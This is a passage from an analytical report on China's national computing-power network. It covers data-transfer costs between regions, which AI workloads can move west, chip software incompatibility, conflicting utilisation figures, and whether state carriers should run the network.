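| 1 gigabit a second | 9.3 days |
| 10 gigabits a second | 22 hours |
| 100 gigabits a second | 2.2 hours |
| 400 gigabits a second | 33 minutes |

The slowest of these lines costs about 160,000 yuan a month, according to Hanso, who gives no separate source for the price. If electricity were 0.3 yuan per kilowatt-hour cheaper in Guizhou than in Beijing, the rent would equal the saving on about 530,000 kilowatt-hours, enough to run roughly 350 H100-equivalents for a month at the efficiency Epoch AI estimates for Huawei's Horinger campus. Moving a smaller job would lose money if cheap electricity were the only benefit and the company had to rent the line for a full month.

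Fang Lei told China Securities Journal that a 100-gigabit line between Jinan and Beijing might have cost more than a million yuan a year in 2024 but now costs 200,000 to 300,000. That is 170 to 250 yuan a month for each gigabit, several hundred times less than Hanso's figure. The short distance between the two cities, about 400 km, can't explain a gap of this size. The two prices are probably for different products, perhaps a guaranteed line for an ordinary business and a bulk connection between data centres. Fang also sells computing from many sites, so he has a reason to present long-distance links as cheap. A customer would need a quote for its own route.

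Renting a fast path by the hour would help more than a lower monthly price. Purple Mountain Laboratories describe a "data express" service that opens such a path within minutes and closes it after the transfer. The older alternative is to ship hard drives, and large cloud companies still send storage devices to customers who want to archive a lot of data.

### Which jobs can move west

Backup and archiving are the easiest workloads to move west. The data travels once, nobody waits for it, and the operator can send it when the network is quiet. Hanso reports that many western centres ended up doing mostly backup and archiving, and that analysts renamed the programme "Eastern Data Western Storage". Offline analysis and film rendering also suit the west if the computing takes much longer than the transfer.

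Training is a good candidate for a distant site if the data is already there or is small compared with the amount of computing. Text takes up little space. China Telecom has collected more than 20 trillion tokens of training data, which would fill roughly 80 terabytes at four bytes a token. A 10-gigabit-per-second line could carry all of it in about 18 hours, while training runs last weeks or months. Raw video from a fleet of test cars is much harder to move, especially if the fleet records more every day.

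Inference can run at a distant site when producing the answer takes much longer than sending the data there and back. A typed question is a few kilobytes, and a 20 ms delay each way adds 40 ms to a reply that takes several seconds. But a program that queries a database in Shanghai a thousand times in a row, waiting for each reply, would spend an extra 40 seconds waiting. Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, similarly told China Securities Journal that if the machines are in the north and the data is in the south, the distance wastes a lot of resources.

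High-frequency trading, connected cars and remote surgery have to stay close to their users. So do cloud games, where the player notices every delay.

Splitting one training run between China Telecom's distant clusters is also impractical for now, because the accelerators exchange results constantly and each exchange would have to cross the country. Purple Mountain Laboratories aims to keep the added communication overhead within 10% for models of up to about 100 billion parameters. However, CAICT wrote in January 2026 that such joint training was still limited to short-distance trials because of its complexity and cost.

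### Why pooled chips are not interchangeable

The Beijing company may find idle accelerators in Guizhou and still be unable to use them, because AI programs rely on software from the chip's maker. A program written for Nvidia's GPUs typically uses Nvidia's CUDA software, which doesn't run on Huawei's Ascend chips. Huawei's equivalent is CANN. Common AI frameworks handle some of the differences, but engineers must rewrite any specially written code and then check that the results match. TeleAI's engineers had to do this when the same model trained differently on two hardware platforms.

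Xia Lixue, who heads the AI infrastructure firm Infinigence (无问芯穹), told China Securities Journal that Chinese computing centres use more than ten kinds of chip, with different software, compilers and communication protocols. CAICT says the country has over 7,000 owners of computing power, whose systems also differ in how outside software can call on them.

Xirang 2.0's "support" for more than 20 kinds of chip probably means that it can list these chips, start jobs on them and measure their use. It doesn't mean that one program runs on all of them. The pool of 118.8 EFLOPS is therefore a set of smaller pools, and a customer whose software needs Nvidia chips can use only the Nvidia part.

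One way around this is to sell the output of a model instead of time on a machine. Tianyi Cloud is building a library of models that already work on Chinese chips, and China Telecom's TokenHub service offers 142 large models. The customer sends text and pays by the token, while the operator deals with the chips. This works well for inference with a standard model, but it doesn't help a company that wants to train its own model with its own code.

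MIIT still treated the general problem as unsolved when it invited firms to develop, by 2026, a platform that hides hardware differences and can train trillion-parameter models. It asked for at least 30 days of stable training on 10,000 accelerators. The longest uninterrupted training TeleAI reported for its earlier models, on up to 8,000 Ascend chips, lasted twelve days.

### What the carriers have shown on live networks

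The carriers have made the most progress with cables. China Telecom has built a new backbone of eight north-south and eight east-west routes, which should shorten detours such as the one from Qingyang through Lanzhou. China Daily's *China bolsters construction of national computing network* (2026) reports that more than 70 transmission corridors between major hubs and key regions had been built by June.

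Newer technologies are at different stages:

| Technology | Purpose | Evidence so far |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Optical switching | Redirects light paths without converting the signal to electricity | China Telecom completed one test on a live network in the first half of 2026 |
| Hollow-core fibre | Cuts delay by about a third, because light travels faster in air than in glass | China Telecom reports use in some high-value applications |
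| Long-distance direct memory access (RDMA) | Lets distant machines read each other's memory with little processor work | CAICT reports successful trials at around 100 km |
| Common identifiers and interfaces | Let one platform find and use another owner's machines | Technical trials in several regions |
| Regional interconnection nodes | Connect the owners in a region to each other and to the national platform | The government has approved 17 |

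China Telecom describes the optical test as using a "50-millisecond" network. That is presumably the time the network needs to switch to another path, since China Telecom already offers delays of less than 50 ms between sites. The RDMA trials covered less than a twentieth of the distance from Guizhou to Beijing. Approval of the nodes doesn't show that they are carrying jobs between owners.

A national committee has also issued nine technical documents on standards for the computing network, according to People's Daily, and its members expect to revise them as operators gain experience.

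Fang Lei doubts that the suppliers should be the ones to combine this capacity. He expects large users to buy from several clouds and write their own software to divide the work, because they care most about cost. These users would need the carriers' cables but not Xirang.

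## How much of the capacity is used, and who would run the network

Some owners of computing power in China have idle machines, while other companies can't get as much computing power as they need. Planners want a shared network to connect them, so its value depends on how much capacity is idle. Published utilisation figures range from 20% to 94%, partly because they measure different things.

### What utilisation measures

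Rack utilisation counts the racks that hold equipment, whether or not anyone uses it. Accelerator utilisation can mean the share of accelerators that customers have rented or reserved, or the share of time that accelerators spend computing. *中国算力过剩是个伪命题* (2026), from the news site Guancha, lists five measures in all, which also include how much speed a training run loses to waiting and repairs, and whether the capacity brings in paying orders.

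A hypothetical park has 1,000 racks, of which 400 hold equipment. Ordinary servers and storage fill 275 of those 400. Each of the other 125 holds one server with eight accelerators, so the park has 1,000 accelerators. Customers have rented 940 of these and keep them busy half the time. While busy, the accelerators reach 35% of their rated speed, about what TeleAI achieved when it trained its models.

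| Measure | Calculation | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rack utilisation | 400 of 1,000 racks | 40% |
| Accelerators rented | 940 of 1,000 | 94% |
| Accelerators busy | 94% × half the time | 47% |
| Rated speed delivered | 47% × 35% | 16% |

All four figures are correct. The 600 empty racks contain no accelerators, so they affect only the first figure. The owner would probably advertise the 94%, but a bank that lent money for the building should ask about the 40%.

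Rented machines can be counted as taken even when most of their capacity is idle. Fang Lei of DataCanvas told China Securities Journal that most customers, apart from companies that build foundation models, struggle to use more than 20% of their GPU capacity in a single application. He compared it to renting a car for a month and driving it for two or three days.

### Idle capacity in 2025

In May 2025, the Beijing Information and Telecommunication Association put rack utilisation in the Gui'an, Qingyang and Zhongwei clusters at 34% to 41%, Hanso reports. The national target for 2023 was 60%.

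Expensive lines and incompatible chips kept some customers away. Hanso also describes local officials chasing subsidies and struggling property investors looking for somewhere to put their money. Zhongwei has since changed its incentives so that builders receive them only after finding customers and installing the equipment.

On 25 July 2025 Reuters cited four sources who put utilisation lower, at around 20% to 30%, but it didn't specify whether they meant racks, rented accelerators or accelerators in active use. The government procurement records that Reuters reviewed are firmer evidence of a building rush. State investment in these centres rose from 2.4 billion yuan in 2023 to 24.7 billion in 2024. Another 12.4 billion had been invested in 2025 by the time of the report, most of it in Xinjiang, which is not a hub node. More than 100 projects were cancelled in the 18 months before the report,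 compared with 11 in 2023.

The NDRC had by then begun a national review of the sector. It tightened scrutiny of projects planned after 20 March 2025 and banned local governments from taking part in small ones. A person familiar with the review told Reuters that new projects would need a purchase agreement from a customer and a minimum utilisation rate, but gave no thresholds.

MIIT was also working with the three state carriers on a service to sell the surplus. CAICT's deputy chief engineer, Chen Yili, told a conference in June 2025 that "everything will be handed over to our cloud" for scheduling. CAICT's national service platform looks like a first version of this service.

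### China Telecom's 94%

In its results for the first half of 2026, China Telecom reports that utilisation of its intelligent computing reached 94%. It doesn't define the measure, but the figure is most likely the share of accelerators that someone has rented or reserved. Keeping a whole fleet computing 94% of the time would be very hard, given repairs, gaps between jobs and customers like those Fang describes.

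Even if 94% is only the share of machines rented out, it is a strong result, because more than a third of the 70.8 EFLOPS that the company owned in June had arrived in the previous six months. If the rate applies to all 70.8 EFLOPS, only about 4 had no user. The users may include China Telecom's own AI institute, which needs thousands of accelerators for training. The rate probably excludes the roughly 48 EFLOPS that belong to other owners, and any idle machines that Xirang could use are more likely to be among those.

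Revenue from intelligent computing grew by 95.0% from a year earlier, though the chairman's statement doesn't give the amount in yuan. This growth is evidence that customers are renting the machines, but not that they keep them busy, because customers who rent by the card-hour pay for idle hours too. Revenue from the company's data-centre business, which it calls AIDC, grew by only 9.3%.

### Whether demand has absorbed the surplus

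Demand for AI has grown rapidly. Huxiu's *警惕算力泡沫* (2026) cites official figures showing that Chinese models processed about 100 billion tokens a day in early 2024 and more than 140 trillion a day in March 2026. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, told investors that almost no card in its cloud was idle, according to Huxiu's *全国500座智算中心* (2026). Dowson Tong of Tencent told China Securities Journal that his company was still short of computing power. Tencent's president had said that the company spent less than planned in 2025 mainly because it couldn't buy enough GPUs.

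China's accelerators may be less idle than several figures from 2026 suggest. The most quoted is an average GPU utilisation below 30%, which Zhang Jin, a Tencent Cloud manager, gave at a Shanghai conference. This is a share of rated output, which Zhang calculated by multiplying two factors: chips run at 0.6 of their potential efficiency, and the load on them is 0.5 of what they could carry. Only the second factor is about idleness, yet Huxiu concludes that 70 of every 100 yuan spent on computing go to idle machines. Measured as a share of rated output, even a cluster in constant use, such as TeleAI's during training, can look two-thirds idle.

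According to CAICT figures reported by Huxiu, Chinese centres supplied about 3.8 billion card-hours of intelligent computing in 2025, and users consumed 1.4 billion, or 36.8%. The supply equals about 430,000 accelerators available all year. If they ran at the speed of the chips in China Mobile's Hohhot centre, they would provide about 145 EFLOPS, less than a fifth of what China had in mid-2025. CAICT's figures therefore seem to leave out most of the country's accelerators, probably including many that large companies keep for themselves.

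Other estimates differ from these. Xia Lixue of Infinigence told China Securities Journal that average utilisation was below 60%, while the research institute of Inspur, a server maker, puts it at about 30%. Both companies sell products that they say make better use of hardware, and the press reports don't include a definition for either figure.

The best independent data on buildings come from the research firm SemiAnalysis. In *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) tracked more than 1,000 facilities and put capacity at over 24 GW. They call the assumption that China's data centres are empty "lazy", and they found that the largest cloud company alone leases a fifth of national capacity. This is good evidence against a general glut, but a lease doesn't show how busy the machines are, and a national total can hide many half-empty local centres.

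Such centres still exist. In September 2026 Huxiu described a western park that used less than half its computing power over the year. A new hall there, built for 100,000 Chinese accelerators, had less than 20% of its racks filled. Racks sit empty outside the west too. Sinnet, a listed data-centre company based in Beijing, filled only about 60% of its racks in 2025, when it added a record 26,000 and lost 759 million yuan.

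Demand has therefore absorbed the advanced machines, but there is no independent evidence that it has absorbed the whole surplus. Liang's *China faces AI compute divide as advanced capacity falls short* (2026) describes a shortage of advanced computing alongside unused lower-tier capacity. As late as November 2026, Zheng Zheng, a manager at a Shanghai network company, told a conference that surplus and shortage coexisted. Yicai Global's *China's Computing Power Sector Faces Resource Mismatch, Experts Say* reports that experts at the conference saw mismatches between chip models, regions and times of day.

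China's intelligent computing capacity nearly tripled in the year to June 2026, so the machines counted in estimates of the 2025 surplus now make up only about 36% of the total. If three-quarters of those machines were still idle, the idle ones would account for 27% of current capacity.

A national figure based on a common definition would settle much of this. China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026) reports that MIIT announced nationwide monitoring of computing power in September, so the ministry may soon be able to publish one.

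### The reported 2 trillion yuan plan

On 9 June 2026 Bloomberg reported that the NDRC and other agencies were drafting a plan to spend around 2 trillion yuan ($295 billion) on data centres over five years. According to one unnamed person cited in Bloomberg's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026), state firms such as China Mobile and China Telecom would operate most of the centres and connect them. Bloomberg said the talks were at an early stage and the details could change. Neither carrier responded to its questions.

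The sum may not be new. Trivium China's *China’s USD 295 billion AI buildout is old news* (2026) points out that officials had already projected about 2 trillion yuan over five years when they launched the guidelines on national data infrastructure in January 2025. But the officials were estimating total investment, and the guidelines cover much more than data centres. Bloomberg describes a spending plan specifically for data centres, paid for mainly with government debt, so the two figures aren't equivalent even though they may have the same origin.

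Officials have since described a different balance between state and market. On 18 June the NDRC's spokeswoman, Li Chao, said that market forces would play the decisive role in building the network, People's Daily reported. On 31 July another NDRC spokesperson, Jiang Yi, put new direct investment between 2026 and 2030 at 4 trillion yuan. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) quotes Jiang as expecting most of it to come from companies, with a lot of room for private capital. Wallstreetcn's *Insights into China's AI Development from Three Consecutive NDRC Press Conferences* (2026) identifies the sum as an estimate by unnamed institutions, so it is not a budget.

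Under a notice from the Shanghai authorities, companies apply, alone or in a consortium, to build the industry nodes that connect to the national platform. Each application has to name an operator.

| Point | Plan reported by Bloomberg | What the government has published |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Money | About 2 trillion yuan over five years, excluding private firms such as Alibaba | An estimated 4 trillion yuan of new investment in 2026–2030 |
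| Main source | Government bonds and state investment funds | Companies |
| Operators | State firms for most of the data centres | Separate operators for regional and industry platforms |
| Domestic equipment | At least 80% | Support for Chinese chips |
| Connection | A unified network by 2028 | Standard links between most public computing power by 2028 |

The two sums could be compatible if the state paid for half of the 4 trillion yuan and private firms paid for the rest, but Xinhua's report has no such breakdown. MIIT had already published the 2028 date that Bloomberg reported, in a 2025 action plan that calls for a "market-led" approach.

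The 80% target may be harder to meet. Huxiu estimates that SMIC, China's largest chipmaker, can make about 2.6 million AI chips a year, against demand for more than 4.2 million. Tom's Hardware's *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid* also warns that domestic production could be too low to meet the 2028 schedule. But Chinese chips can support large sites. The NDRC announced in July that the first cluster of 100,000 Chinese accelerators was in operation.

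The clearest change since June has been in who may build data centres. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *China Bulletin* (2026) describes reported guidance from the NDRC, MIIT and the National Data Administration. The guidance bars local governments and state-owned firms from building data centres below 300 million yuan, 1,000 racks and 2,500 kilowatts, requires approval for medium-sized ones and limits large ones to the national hubs. Projects outside the hubs lose subsidies and access to the grid. Developers who misreport a project's size can't file new projects for three years. China Telecom already plans to have most of its capacity at the hubs, so these rules should hurt it less than they hurt county governments.

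By early December the government had not publicly adopted the plan Bloomberg described, and its national plans of October and November did not name an operator.

### Should the state carriers run it?

The carriers' main advantage is that they own the backbone. Moving a large dataset to a distant site requires a fast line, and China Telecom can provide both the line and the machines. It could also open a fast path for a few hours, whereas a private cloud would first have to rent one. The research firm Omdia expects the plan to give state carriers a more central role in Chinese AI, according to RCR Wireless' *China's reported AIDC plan could put telcos at center of AI ecosystem*. Fang Lei, who expects large customers to combine several clouds themselves, wants the state to provide the infrastructure and leave the trading to competing firms.

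Supporters can also argue that state companies can build before customers arrive. That is how railways and mobile networks reached poor regions in China. China Telecom had 28.9 billion yuan of free cash flow in the first half of 2026, but it doesn't outspend the private clouds. Its total capital spending, including on mobile networks, was 32.4 billion yuan in those six months, while Tencent spent 31.9 billion in the first quarter alone. The reported plan would cost 400 billion yuan a year, about six times China Telecom's current capital spending. The carriers' real financial advantage would be access to government bonds.

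Building early also left the racks in Gui'an and Zhongwei empty. Local governments often judge a centre by its investment, number of racks and rated computing power, as Huxiu explains, while companies care about the hours they can sell and the cost of inference. The state responds by requiring a purchase agreement before construction, and Zhongwei has its own version of this requirement. So far China Telecom seems to have bought accelerators about as fast as it could find users for them. It might be less careful if the state provided most of the money.

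The carriers' close ties to government matter because Bloomberg's sources expect the network to spread AI in health care, transport and city management. China Telecom also has its "national cloud" role. But building for expected government demand is risky. A project manager told Reuters that investors had built too much because they expected government bodies and state firms to buy the computing power.

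Privately owned cloud companies have more of the customers. sinocities put the combined market share of Alibaba, Tencent and Huawei at 75% in 2024. If they were the three largest, Tianyi Cloud was fourth at best. It is still a big business, with revenue of 61.8 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, up 7.8%. That growth implies revenue of 57.3 billion yuan in the first half of 2025, which doubles to roughly 115 billion for the full year. CAICT puts the Chinese cloud market at just over a trillion yuan in 2025, so Tianyi Cloud's share would be about 11%.

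That share probably overstates China Telecom's position. Its entire "Intelligence Business", which includes computing power, platforms, data, models and applications, brought in only 31.1 billion yuan in the same six months. At least 30.7 billion yuan of what the company calls cloud revenue, or almost half, must therefore come from elsewhere in its accounts, perhaps from network services sold with the cloud. A ranking by rented computing alone could be quite different.

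Engineering experience is another argument for the private firms. Tong describes matching many kinds of work to many kinds of chip as "a very complex optimisation problem", and Tencent has worked on it for its own products. China Telecom can reply that it has trained very large models on thousands of Huawei processors, which is also difficult. But running one company's training cluster is different from running a market for thousands of owners, and the carriers have shown less ability to do that. By the end of 2025 their test networks had delivered about 16 million card-hours, around 1% of the 1.4 billion that CAICT counted as used in that year.

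The operator doesn't have to be a carrier. In Zhengzhou, a subsidiary of the computer maker Sugon works on the core node of the national supercomputing internet. Its vice-president Cao Zhiguang told Xinhua that scheduling across centres had raised use of the whole network from under 50% to full load. He was describing his own company's product and didn't define the measure, so the figure is weak evidence of how much use rose.

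The most serious objection is a conflict of interest. Suppose a customer requests 500 accelerators through Xirang, and both China Telecom and a private firm have them free. China Telecom earns more if the job goes to its own machines, and it may also set the price of the line that the private firm needs to reach the customer. The public design reduces this problem a little, because the national platform issues the identifiers and all nodes must follow common rules, but a platform could still list its owner's machines first. Preventing that would take rules on ranking, equal line prices and perhaps a separate company to run the exchange. China did something similar with electricity in 2002, when it separated the grid companies from the large power producers.

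Jing, Zhang and Li (2026), however, argue that the computing network can't simply copy the power grid or the telephone network, because computing jobs can run at different times and places and the technical standards still differ. They recommend operating the network at several levels. If a training job can wait until tonight or run in another province, the network needs a central dispatcher less than a power grid does, because a grid has to balance supply and demand every second.

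A single state-run scheduler could also influence who gets scarce AI computing. Chen's promise to hand "everything" to one cloud suggests this, and the 80% rule would limit customers' choice of chips. But neither Reuters nor Bloomberg reports a plan to ration computing between companies, and Bloomberg says it is unclear how the network would work alongside the private clouds. The controls reported so far cover who may build data centres and where.
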